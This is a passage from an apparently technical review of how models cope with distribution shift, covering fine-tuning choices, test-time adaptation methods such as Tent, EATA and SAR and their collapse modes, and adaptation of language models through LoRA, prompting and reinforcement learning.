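The study is good evidence that the ranking can reverse, but it doesn't show that severity alone reversed it. The order of the shifts by severity is a judgement based on how many conditions changed, and the source data changed as well. The dataset shift experiment had a source collection of 2,081 recordings, while the orientation experiment drew on one with 17,716. Full fine-tuning may have done more damage in the dataset shift partly because it had fewer examples to learn from.

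The settings may also have put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Chelouche and colleagues trained every method for 60 passes over the data at the same learning rate and did not try training the head first or interpolating. Given how strongly the learning rate affected CLIP under shift, gentler fine-tuning might have lost less.

On the dataset shift, the choice of pretrained network mattered more than the type of adapter. Replacing a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs with DINOv3 added 8.5 points on average, while replacing ordinary LoRA on the attention layers with PiSSA on all layers added 1.1. On the orientation shift, changing the network added 3.5 points and changing the adapter added 4.2. These results come from two radar collections and small networks, so the exact margins are unlikely to carry over to other fields.

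### Broader comparisons

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets from ten tasks. With all the fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning was better than training only the head on most tasks. With ten examples per class, training only the head was better on 40% of the tasks.

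This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, whose linear probes performed better on eight of ten shifts, even with large datasets. Different pretrained features may explain part of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues mostly used networks pretrained on captions or unlabelled images, and their results reversed when the features were worse. The number of shifts that favour each method also depends on which shifts are tested, as CIFAR-10.1 and DomainNet illustrate.

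Wenzel and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on the original data and found four patterns across pairs of original and shifted datasets. For some pairs, the two accuracies rose together. For others, models with nearly the same original accuracy differed widely under shift, all the models failed under shift, or there was no clear relation. They found no pair in which higher original accuracy systematically went with lower shifted accuracy. This does not rule out feature distortion, because they compared many different networks, whereas Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of training the same one, and a training method can damage a network even if the general trend across networks holds.

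#### When there are few images for fine-tuning

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tests whether methods that work with large datasets also work with roughly 1,000 to 30,000 images. The datasets were ImageNet, iWildCam (wildlife photographs) and Camelyon (tissue images from several hospitals). The table shows accuracy on shifted data, averaged over three training set sizes. The results in the second and third rows come from freezing the pretrained network and training only a classifier. DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, was pretrained on ImageNet without labels.

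| Model | ImageNet shifts | Wildlife, new cameras | Tissue, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4% | 16.8% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, new classifier | 27.5% | 19.1% | 77.3% |
| DINO, new classifier | 22.0% | 19.8% | 84.3% |

On the ImageNet shifts, using CLIP zero-shot worked better than training on the few available images. On tissue images, zero-shot CLIP was close to chance on the two classes, and DINO was the better starting point despite pretraining on far fewer images.

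Singh and colleagues also tested head-first training, model soups and interpolation. They counted a method as an improvement only if accuracy on shifted data rose and exceeded what accuracy on the original data would predict. Methods that helped with large datasets often did not help with smaller ones. On tissue images, for example, head-first training of CLIP helped with the full dataset but not with 15,000 images.

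They conclude that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method to improve robustness significantly across datasets and amounts of data. This overstates the case for interpolation, because on tissue images they set α to 1, which uses the fine-tuned weights alone. The improvement there must come from CLIP and how they fine-tuned it. Their baseline also used a different pretrained network, so the gains reflect changes in both network and method.

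#### Recent studies of large vision models

Updating fewer weights may not always be safer. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning consistently outperformed adapters with extremely few examples, without overfitting. The weights hardly moved, and the vector of changes in each transformer block had a length of only 0.01 to 0.07. The experiments tested how well models learn a new task from a few examples, so they don't show how a model would do after a further shift. Still, they suggest that the number of trainable weights is a poor measure of risk, since full fine-tuning can leave a network almost unchanged.

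On ImageNet and its shifts, however, a small update can be enough. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* includes a version that updates a single layer of CLIP and was competitive with full fine-tuning, head-first training and interpolation on these datasets.

When the network is frozen, there is still a choice of which features to use. A linear probe normally uses the last layer, but *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that features from intermediate layers were more robust when the new data differed strongly from the pretraining data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same trend for a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The last layer still worked well for flowers and ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, while intermediate layers became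 more useful for images with altered contrast or speckle noise. This second study ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which depends on the difficulty of the task as well as its distance from the pretraining data. Frozen features may still be worth using when the last layer gives poor results.

### Which method to choose

The table gives the choice that the evidence best supports in each case. "Much" fine-tuning data means tens of thousands of images or more.

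| Fine-tuning data | Expected shift | Pretrained model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much | Mild | Any | Full fine-tuning, head first |
| Much | Severe | Already does the task to some extent | Full fine-tuning, then interpolation |
| Much | Severe | Good features but no usable head | Full fine-tuning, head first |
| Little | Any | Already does the task well | The original model, or interpolation |
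| Little | Mild | No usable head | Linear probe and full fine-tuning, compared |
| Little | Severe | Features only partly suited to the task | Adapters, with a new head trained on target labels |

The first three rows have the most support. The last row depends mainly on the radar study, so it's only a reasonable first attempt. For the row above it, Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning beat a linear probe on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class, but the test data in that work had no shift.

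Often nobody knows how severe the next shift will be. Accuracy on data like the fine-tuning data is a weak guide for choosing a method, since relying on it in the radar study would have meant choosing full fine-tuning for every shift. Wenzel and colleagues found that the best predictor of accuracy on one shifted dataset was accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task. A hospital with scans from three machines could therefore fine-tune on two, use the third to choose between the methods, and then train the final model on all three.

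## Adapting without labels during use

Target labels often arrive late or not at all. A car can drive into fog within minutes, before anyone has labelled a foggy image. Test-time adaptation needs only the unlabelled images, and it can restore much of the accuracy lost to severe image corruption. It can also make a model worse, as it did with the traffic forecaster on weekends, and in the worst cases it makes a working model useless.

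### Replacing the normalisation statistics

The simplest method changes only the mean μ and standard deviation σ in the batch normalisation layers, which turn each internal value x into

γ(x − μ)/σ + β

with a learned scale γ and offset β. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, studied what happens when one estimates μ and σ from the new inputs instead of the training data. The learned weights do not change.

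Suppose one channel of the network has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean photographs, and fog changes these to 14 and 1. A value of 15 in a foggy photograph is then one standard deviation above average. The layer converts it to 1 if it uses the new statistics, but the old ones would give 2.5, which later layers rarely received in training. The method corrects any corruption that only shifts and rescales a channel, for the same reason that a change of level doesn't affect a forecaster that standardises its input.

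The correction relies on estimates from the batch, which are noisy if the batch is small and biased if it is unbalanced. For example, if a channel is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, normalising a batch with equal numbers of both gives dogs +1 and cats −1. In a batch of only dogs, every value equals the mean, so every dog gets 0 and the channel no longer distinguishes dogs from cats.

### Entropy minimisation

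Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021), in *Tent*, also use the model's own predictions. Tent replaces the normalisation statistics and then adjusts the scales γ and offsets β to make predictions more confident. It measures lack of confidence by entropy. For a batch of B inputs and C classes, the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σ_c p(c|xᵢ) ln p(c|xᵢ)

where p(c|xᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to class c for input xᵢ. Tent takes one gradient step per batch and needs no source data.

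This loss cannot distinguish a correct prediction from a wrong one. With two classes, moving the probability of the favoured class from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) whether or not that class is right. If p is the probability of "dog" and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) is its log-odds, the slope of the entropy H is

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Gradient descent therefore raises z when it is positive and lowers it when it is negative. This makes each prediction more confident, so updating on a wrong prediction alone would never correct it.

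Tent can still fix errors because all inputs share the same scales and offsets. If most predictions are right, the settings that make them more confident may also correct some wrong ones, but if most are wrong, the shared settings spread the errors. The loss also reaches its minimum when the model assigns every input to one class with certainty. Researchers say that a model collapses when it approaches this useless solution.

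### Filtering inputs and steadying the updates

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) try to exclude unreliable inputs in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. Their method, EATA, skips any input whose entropy exceeds 0.4 ln C, which is 0.92 nats for ten classes and 2.76 for a thousand. It also skips inputs whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, since these add little. Finally, it penalises changes to parameters that matter for source data, with the penalty

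λ Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here θⱼ⁰ is the original value of parameter j, and Fⱼ estimates how strongly the model's predictions on source-like data depend on that parameter. The entropy filter removes uncertain predictions but keeps confident errors.

SAR adds protection against the errors that remain. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, observed that gradients grew very large and then fell to almost nothing as a model collapsed. SAR keeps EATA's entropy threshold and replaces the ordinary gradient step with a two-stage one:

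1. It computes the gradient g of the entropy and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy most, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. It computes the gradient again at that point and uses it to update the original θ.

SAR favours flat regions of the loss, where one bad update changes little. It also restores the original parameters if a moving average of the entropy falls below 0.2, because a collapsed model has abnormally low entropy.

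Niu and colleagues tested the parts with a vision transformer on ImageNet-C images at the highest severity. They averaged accuracy over three difficult streams: images in class order, images with mixed corruptions, and images arriving one at a time. Tent alone reached 37.2%. Adding the filter raised this to 52.9%, then the two-stage update raised it to 55.8% and the recovery rule to 57.1%, so most of the improvement came from filtering out inputs.

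### Gains and losses over 75 conditions

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three of these methods on every combination of the 15 corruptions and five severity levels in CIFAR-10-C. For each combination, they started with a fresh copy of the same network, which used batch normalisation, and ran it on 10,000 images in batches of 200.

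| Severity | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

The benefit grew with severity, from 4 points at level 1 to almost 25 at level 5. Gains were largest for noise and smallest for weather effects, partly because weather effects had lowered accuracy less to begin with. Averaged over all conditions, Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points and the new statistics alone raised it by 12.2, so entropy minimisation added only about one point. It added about three on the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with new statistics and to 67.0% with Tent.

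EATA scored almost the same as the new statistics alone. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that filtering for reliability can leave too few inputs to learn from. A more likely cause is their setting for the other filter, which rejects a prediction if its cosine similarity to the running average exceeds 0.05. With ten equally common classes, the average is close to 0.1 for each class, so even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32. The filter would therefore reject nearly everything after the first batch. With ImageNet's thousand classes, a fully confident prediction would have a similarity of 0.03 and pass. The result is therefore weak evidence about how EATA performs with a suitable threshold.

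Each method also reduced accuracy in a few conditions, six for Tent and seven for each of the others. The losses were small and occurred under mild or moderate changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.1 points and the new statistics alone lost 0.8, so most of the harm came from replacing good statistics with estimates from 200 images, rather than from entropy minimisation.

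Larger batches reduce that problem. On six of the corruptions, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 improved accuracy with new statistics from 82.3% to 83.6%. Tent's accuracy peaked at 85.1% with batches of 128 and fell to 84.8% at 512, perhaps because larger batches leave fewer gradient steps for the same number of images.

### Collapse when updates accumulate

Lee and colleagues (2022) obtained a far worse result with MEMO, which Zhang, Levine and Finn (2022) designed for single images. MEMO makes many altered copies of an image, averages the model's predictions for them, and minimises the entropy of that average. The entropy is low only when the predictions are confident and agree. The standard version updates the whole network and restores the original weights before the next image.

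Lee and colleagues compared this reset with an online version that keeps every update. They also repeated the experiment while updating only part of the network, which is surgical fine-tuning without labels. In the table, "early layers" means the first two layers for CIFAR-10-C and the first block for ImageNet-C.

| Part updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
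|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All weights | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Early layers | 69.0% | 75.5% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Keeping all the updates ruined the ImageNet model. Resetting the model after each image avoided this but gained only 1.3 points, because nothing carried over from one image to the next. Keeping the updates but restricting them to the first block gained 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, the fully updated model got worse as it processed more images, while the model with only its first layer updated got better.

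Adapting early layers worked well for image corruptions, as it had with labelled data. Freezing the later layers also limited the damage the errors could do. Adapting an early block would be a poor choice for a shift that affects the later layers, and without labels there is no direct way to compare the options.

#### Signs of an approaching collapse

Niu and colleagues looked inside collapsing models for warning signs. One is redundancy, the extent to which the model's D features duplicate each other:

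R = (1/(D − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} C²ᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j over a batch. It is 0 if the features are uncorrelated and D if they all rise and fall together. The other sign is inequity, a bias towards some classes. To measure it, they average the features of a batch, pass the average through the classifier, and subtract the entropy of the resulting prediction from ln C. If the average of many different images looks to the classifier like one particular class, inequity is high.

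Both quantities rose with severity even before adaptation, and rose much faster at the highest severity levels. For a vision transformer on Gaussian noise, redundancy rose by 3.1 from level 1 to level 2 and by 97.9 from level 4 to level 5. The features of a severely corrupted image therefore contain much less independent information, which gives entropy minimisation a worse starting point.

However, a high starting value does not mean that collapse will follow. On the same transformer, Tent raised accuracy from about 9% to 42% under level-5 Gaussian noise but collapsed under shot noise, where accuracy fell from 7% to 1%. Redundancy stayed stable or fell while accuracy was improving and surged only when collapse set in. Inequity was the earlier warning sign, since it began to accelerate soon after adaptation to a severe shift started. In most of the eight collapses that Niu and colleagues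 list, the model ended up predicting the class it was biased towards at the start.

They also tried improving the features first. On Gaussian noise with images in class order, Tent reduced a ResNet's accuracy from 17.9% to 2.6%. After six preparatory updates that reduced redundancy and inequity, accuracy reached 33.5%. This supports the idea that the starting state matters, though the preparatory updates are also adaptation and may account for some of the gain.

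SAR², an extension of SAR, applies both penalties throughout. It stores an average feature vector for each predicted class, so it can compute the penalties even when a batch contains only one image or images from only one class.

### Why adaptation helps in one study and destroys the model in another

The two results differ partly because the models started in different states. In the 75-condition study, changing the batch normalisation statistics raised accuracy from 27% to 64% even in the worst condition, so Tent had much more reliable predictions to work with than those of the unadapted model. A network without batch normalisation cannot be improved this way first, so Tent has to rely on the network's original predictions.

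Pretrained weights affect how well Tent works, even when the architecture is the same. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied Tent to a vision transformer that scored 55.5% on a mixture of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 5, and accuracy rose to 63.2%. Niu and colleagues used the same mixture and a transformer of the same size, but their pretrained weights gave an accuracy of 29.9%, which Tent reduced to 16.5%. At level 3, their transformer started at 53.8%, and Tent raised its accuracy to 70.2%. A model with low accuracy has more room to improve, but its predictions are also a worse guide for adaptation.

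#### Batch composition and architecture

Guha Majumdar and Saha used large batches with one corruption at a time, which are ideal conditions for batch normalisation. Niu and colleagues tested a ResNet with batch normalisation at level 5, changing one condition at a time. Tent reached 42.6% accuracy when each corruption came separately in batches of 64, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. Its accuracy was 2.3% with all corruptions mixed together, 2.1% with images in class order, and 0.1% (no better than guessing among a thousand classes) with one image at a time. Batches of 1,024 raised accuracy on the mixture to only 16.4%.

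Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so other images in the batch cannot distort them. This removes one cause of failure, but the entropy loss is still a weakness. Tent lowered the accuracy of a ResNet with group normalisation from 30.6% to 25.1% even when each corruption came separately and the classes were shuffled.

The table shows how a transformer with layer normalisation performed at level 5 in less favourable streams. In the last column, the model was tested on all 15 corruptions one after another, with images in class order and no scheduled resets.

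| Method | Class order | One image at a time | Mixed corruptions | Long sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| MEMO, reset after each image | 39.1% | 39.1% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Tent | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% | 2.3% |
| EATA | 49.9% | 46.6% | 55.7% | 15.7% |
| SAR | 58.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| SAR² | 64.6% | 67.4% | 61.2% | 63.4% |

SAR was less dependable on the ResNet with group normalisation. In the long sequence it averaged 27.4%, below the unadapted model, while SAR² reached 49.3%.

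#### Length of the stream

Errors need time to build up. Each condition in the 75-condition study lasted only 50 batches. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran 256 batches of severe corruptions without a reset and found no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent was 2 points more accurate than when the noise first appeared. But the mixed stream of Niu and colleagues had 750,000 images, or nearly 12,000 batches, so the 256-batch test cannot rule out a later collapse. However, a badly biased model can collapse even within a single corruption.

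#### Conflicting updates in mixed streams

Mixed corruptions cause problems beyond their effect on the normalisation statistics. Fan and colleagues ran Tent separately on each of the 15 corruptions and compared the directions in which the parameters had moved. The cosine similarity between pairs averaged 0.69, where 1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones, but it was close to zero for some pairs. An update that helps with one corruption may therefore do little for another. Still, the directions were similar on average, which would explain why a single set of updates worked fairly well for their better-trained transformer.

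Their own method, MoETTA, keeps several sets of layer-normalisation parameters and learns to choose one for each image at each layer. It reached 67.2% accuracy on the corruption mixture, 4 points more than Tent, and took slightly more computing time. It also beat Tent by 4 points on a broader mixture that added sketches, artistic renditions and difficult photographs. MoETTA needs a separate loss that spreads the images over the sets. Without it, accuracy on the corruption mixture fell to 26.3%.

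### Different shifts favour different methods

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods on one CLIP model and sorts most of them into three families. The first changes model parameters, the second stores information from earlier images, and the third combines evidence from the current image without storing anything. Because CLIP represents each class by text, a method can change these text representations and leave the image network unchanged.

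The table shows average accuracy for selected methods. The natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The specialised tasks include recognising pets, flowers, aircraft and satellite scenes.

| Method | What it changes or uses | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPS | Text representation of each class | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
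| OnZeta | Class frequencies estimated from earlier images | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| ZERO | A vote over altered copies of the image | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, using selected images | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

The best method differed for each kind of shift. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur disturb the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control. In the natural shifts, the classes are familiar but look different, so moving the class representations is often enough. Specialised tasks contain classes that CLIP recognises less well, and a single image provides little information about how these classes differ, so methods that collect evidence over many images have an advantage.

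A method's family only loosely indicates which shifts it handles well. TPS and DeYO both change parameters, but they change different ones, so each is strong where the other is weak. On natural shifts, a method that stores information came within half a point of TPS. Some methods failed on corruptions, with averages below 5%. A more useful guide is whether a method changes the part that the shift has disturbed.

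#### Label shift within a stream

The images in a stream often come in runs, as when a wildlife camera films the same herd for an hour. The class frequencies then change from moment to moment, even if they balance out over a year. Tent with batch normalisation failed badly on such streams. The CLIP methods that Huang and colleagues tested were fairly stable, but most did no better than the original model, and they got worse as the runs got longer.

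Two methods designed for such streams, StatA and MOON, classify a whole batch jointly, using the likely frequency of each class in it. If nearly every image in a batch looks like a zebra, a doubtful one is probably a zebra too. When each class came separately, StatA reached 53.5% accuracy and MOON reached 71.0%, far above all the other methods. The extra accuracy comes from the order of the images, so it would largely disappear in a shuffled stream.

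### Confidence stops being informative

Adaptation can make a model's predicted probabilities misleading even when it raises accuracy. Calibration error measures this by grouping predictions of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, their gap is 30 percentage points.

Niu and colleagues measured calibration on level-5 corruptions with shuffled classes. On the transformer, Tent raised accuracy from 29.9% to 47.9% but also raised the calibration error from 7.0% to 22.3%. On the ResNet with group normalisation, accuracy fell and the calibration error rose from 8.4% to 48.7%. Adding the inequity penalty to Tent gave higher accuracy and reduced the calibration error to 4.9% on the transformer and 7.5% on the ResNet. Both errors were lower than those of the unadapted models, so adaptation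 does not have to make a model overconfident.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* that calibration error grows as adaptation continues. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, Tent's calibration error tripled between the start and end of adaptation, although the noise stayed the same. A correction fitted once, before deployment, would therefore soon be out of date.

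Nam and colleagues instead estimate confidence separately for each image. Their method, SICL, randomly changes the mean and spread of the first layer's features, which mostly affect an image's style, such as its colours and texture. The new confidence is the share of altered versions for which the model's prediction stays the same. They report a calibration error 13 points lower than with conventional methods, but give this figure as an average in one place and as a maximum in another. A collapsed model predicts the same class for every version, so this share alone would give it full confidence. SICL includes a correction for that case, but restoring the model's accuracy requires changing the model itself.

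### Resets, monitoring and gradual adaptation

The most direct protection against collapse is to return to the original weights. Huang and colleagues studied how often to do this with TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image and normally resets it every time. When they let the updates accumulate, accuracy fell further the longer they waited between resets. Without any resets, it dropped below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Resets must come before the model degrades, but far enough apart for useful changes to accumulate. How quickly a model degrades depends on the model and the shift, so an interval tuned on mild corruptions may be too long for severe ones.

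MEMO avoids the question by resetting after every image, but it took more than 15 hours to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, while Tent took under two minutes. Most of this difference comes from MEMO's use of 64 altered copies of each image rather than from the reset.

A reset triggered by low entropy may come late because low entropy is a symptom of collapse. In the long sequence with the group-normalised ResNet, another method with SAR's recovery rule stayed below 1% accuracy for six consecutive corruptions. It recovered only after a reset, reaching 53.6% on the contrast corruption. In class-ordered streams, adding the rule to Tent raised that ResNet's average accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the 30.6% it had without adaptation.

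#### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring aims to warn of a failure before users notice it. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that raises an alert when performance is at risk. Without labels, any such monitor needs assumptions about how the shift affects errors, as other unlabelled diagnoses do. The model's average confidence is a particularly poor signal here because Tent raises it by design. A sudden concentration of predictions in one class is a better signal, unless the stream naturally contains runs of the same class.

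The updated model can be compared with a frozen copy of the original, and a few labels show which of the two is right. In the experiment of Lee and colleagues, 20 random labels would have been ample to detect the collapse in accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, since the frozen model would get about nine right and the updated one probably none. Reliably detecting the one-point losses on mild corruptions takes thousands of labels. Where the original model is already accurate, leaving it alone is usually safer.

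#### Small steps towards a large shift

When a large shift happens gradually, the intermediate data can help a model adapt. In self-training, the model labels new inputs and then trains on those labels. Gradual self-training does this in stages through the intermediate data, so the model adapts to only a small change at each stage.

Suppose a blood test gives readings from 1 to 2 for healthy patients and from 3 to 4 for ill ones, with a cutoff of 2.5. Over several months, the instrument drifts upwards by 2 units, so healthy patients now read 3 to 4 and ill ones 5 to 6. The old cutoff now labels everyone as ill, and training on those labels would only reinforce the error.

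Now suppose the clinic updates the cutoff after every 0.4 units of drift. After the first step, healthy patients read 1.4 to 2.4 and ill ones 3.4 to 4.4, so the old cutoff still labels them all correctly. The clinic then moves the cutoff to 2.9, halfway between the two groups, which works for the next step. After five steps the cutoff is 4.5, the right value for the final readings, and the clinic has used no new labels.

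Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove an error bound for this procedure, gradual self-training, in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. The bound holds in settings where adapting directly to the final distribution can fail completely. They find that even with unlimited data, the procedure needs regularisation and must use definite labels rather than probabilities. In their experiments, it improved accuracy on gradually rotated digits and on Portraits, a dataset of yearbook photographs.

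The method needs ordered data from the intermediate stages and classes that stay separated throughout. In the blood test, a jump of more than 0.5 units between updates would put some healthy patients above the cutoff, and training on the resulting wrong labels could carry the error into later updates. A camera moving from clear air into thickening fog may record the intermediate stages, but a hospital that replaces its scanner overnight has no intermediate data to train on.

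## Adapting language models to new domains and tasks

A large language model is trained on so much public text that it is often unclear whether a new document lies outside its source distribution. Four kinds of change still cause problems. A company's documents may contain vocabulary or facts that were not in the training data. A task may require an unfamiliar format, such as diagnosis codes instead of prose. Documents may come from a later period, when terms and topics have changed. Or the task may need a skill that the model did not learn in pretraining.

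For language models, the input x is the text so far and the label y is the right continuation. New vocabulary is mostly a covariate shift. An updated fact is a concept shift, since the same question now has a different answer. A new format also changes the right continuation, even if the model has already learned everything the answer should contain.

| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
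| In-context learning | Only the prompt, which contains examples or documents | Material short enough for the prompt |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights | Prompts with target answers |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Prompts and a way to score the model's own answers |

LoRA can be combined with either kind of training, because it only restricts how the weights may change.

### Eliciting an old skill or teaching a new one

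Adaptation has much less to do if the model already has the skill. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tried to measure how often this is so. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 on 18 language models, for 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and 9 behaviours, such as answering in a given language. If z is the input to a layer and m is its average over many prompts, then LoRA's contribution splits into two parts:

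BAz = BAm + BA(z − m)

LoRA's effect on a model can be split into a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant part, the models retained 85% of LoRA's gain on the tasks. They also trained one constant vector per layer from scratch, which gave an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the unadapted models. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this meant training about 40,000 parameters instead of 9.2 million.

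A constant vector cannot compute different answers to different questions, so the frozen model must compute them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly uses what the model already contains. Consistent with this, the constant part kept 92% of the gain on simple rules that the models could already follow, such as returning the last word of the input. It kept 74% on an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, which the models could learn only from the adaptation data.

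The conclusion is a little too strong, though. A constant vector trained on the cipher or the table did as well as LoRA, so matching LoRA does not prove that the model had the skill before training. Removing the constant part left 61% of LoRA's gain on the tasks, and other ways of removing it left 75% or 84%. Either part alone can therefore produce much of the gain.

Early checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-7B give clearer evidence that eliciting an ability differs from teaching one. After 9 billion tokens (word pieces) of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a constant vector worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the constant vector worked for 38 to 41. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until 105 billion tokens, so before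 then the model had no ability for a constant vector to elicit.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

New facts can be put into a language model's prompt or trained into its weights, and the model generalises differently in each case. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by either putting a training set into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuning the model on the same set.

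One dataset describes fictional celebrities, for instance "Daphne Barrington" as the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description. The test gives one of these descriptions and scores four possible names. With the dataset in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After plain fine-tuning, it was almost never right, a failure that earlier work had named the reversal curse. This was worse than guessing. The training set also contained other celebrities whose names did follow their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model favoured those names whatever the question was.

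Fine-tuning a language model on a sentence that gives a name and then a description makes the description more probable after the name, but nothing in the training objective makes the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use it in either direction.

The reversal curse is weaker when facts support each other. Lampinen and colleagues also built a hierarchy of 110 categories with real-world properties and relations, replaced the real terms with nonsense words, and described the hierarchy in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answer. Prompting still did better overall. But when the articles gave only a category's parent category, prompting hardly improved on fine-tuning, and both did poorly.

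Adding model-generated text to the fine-tuning data can close the gap between fine-tuning and prompting. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to write out what follows from a document given all the others. On the celebrity test, adding this text brought fine-tuning about level with prompting, and on several other tests fine-tuning did better. The added text only states consequences that were implicit in the original data, and the extra computation happens during training instead of with every later prompt.

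These results all come from one model, which is now old. Lampinen and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, because earlier studies found both the reversal curse and successful reversal in prompts across several models. With the largest datasets, they included only one document in eight in the prompt, partly because the documents interfered with each other as the prompt grew.

#### When examples in the prompt stop helping

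In-context learning can itself fail under a shift. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, work this out for a transformer with a single layer. Its prompt contains inputs with their answers, followed by a new query. The model predicts a weighted average of the answers, and the weights come from its attention. If there are K possible inputs, equally common in the prompt, the examples that match the query together receive the weight

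e^α / (e^α + Σ e^β)

Here α measures how strongly the model links the query to matching examples, and the sum has one β for each of the K − 1 other inputs. Training makes α much larger than the βs, so the model nearly copies the right answer from the prompt.

Now suppose the new inputs are all perpendicular to the training inputs. Then α and every β are zero, and each input gets weight 1/K. With K = 4, three quarters of the weight falls on irrelevant examples, although the prompt contains the correct answer. Adding more examples in the same proportions does not help.

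The same failure can occur even when the new inputs span the same space as the old ones. If the query points in the direction of the average training input, the attention is again uniform. The distance between the old and new input spaces is therefore not enough to predict whether prompting will work. Large models have many layers and far more varied training, so the theory is better evidence that such failures are possible than that they are common.

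### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Training a model's weights can damage its old skills, though reinforcement learning seems to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that someone else supplied. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable.

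Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's answers. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y|x), the divergence for that prompt is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) ln( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

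It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the trained model gives very low probability to answers that were likely before training. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over prompts from the new task.

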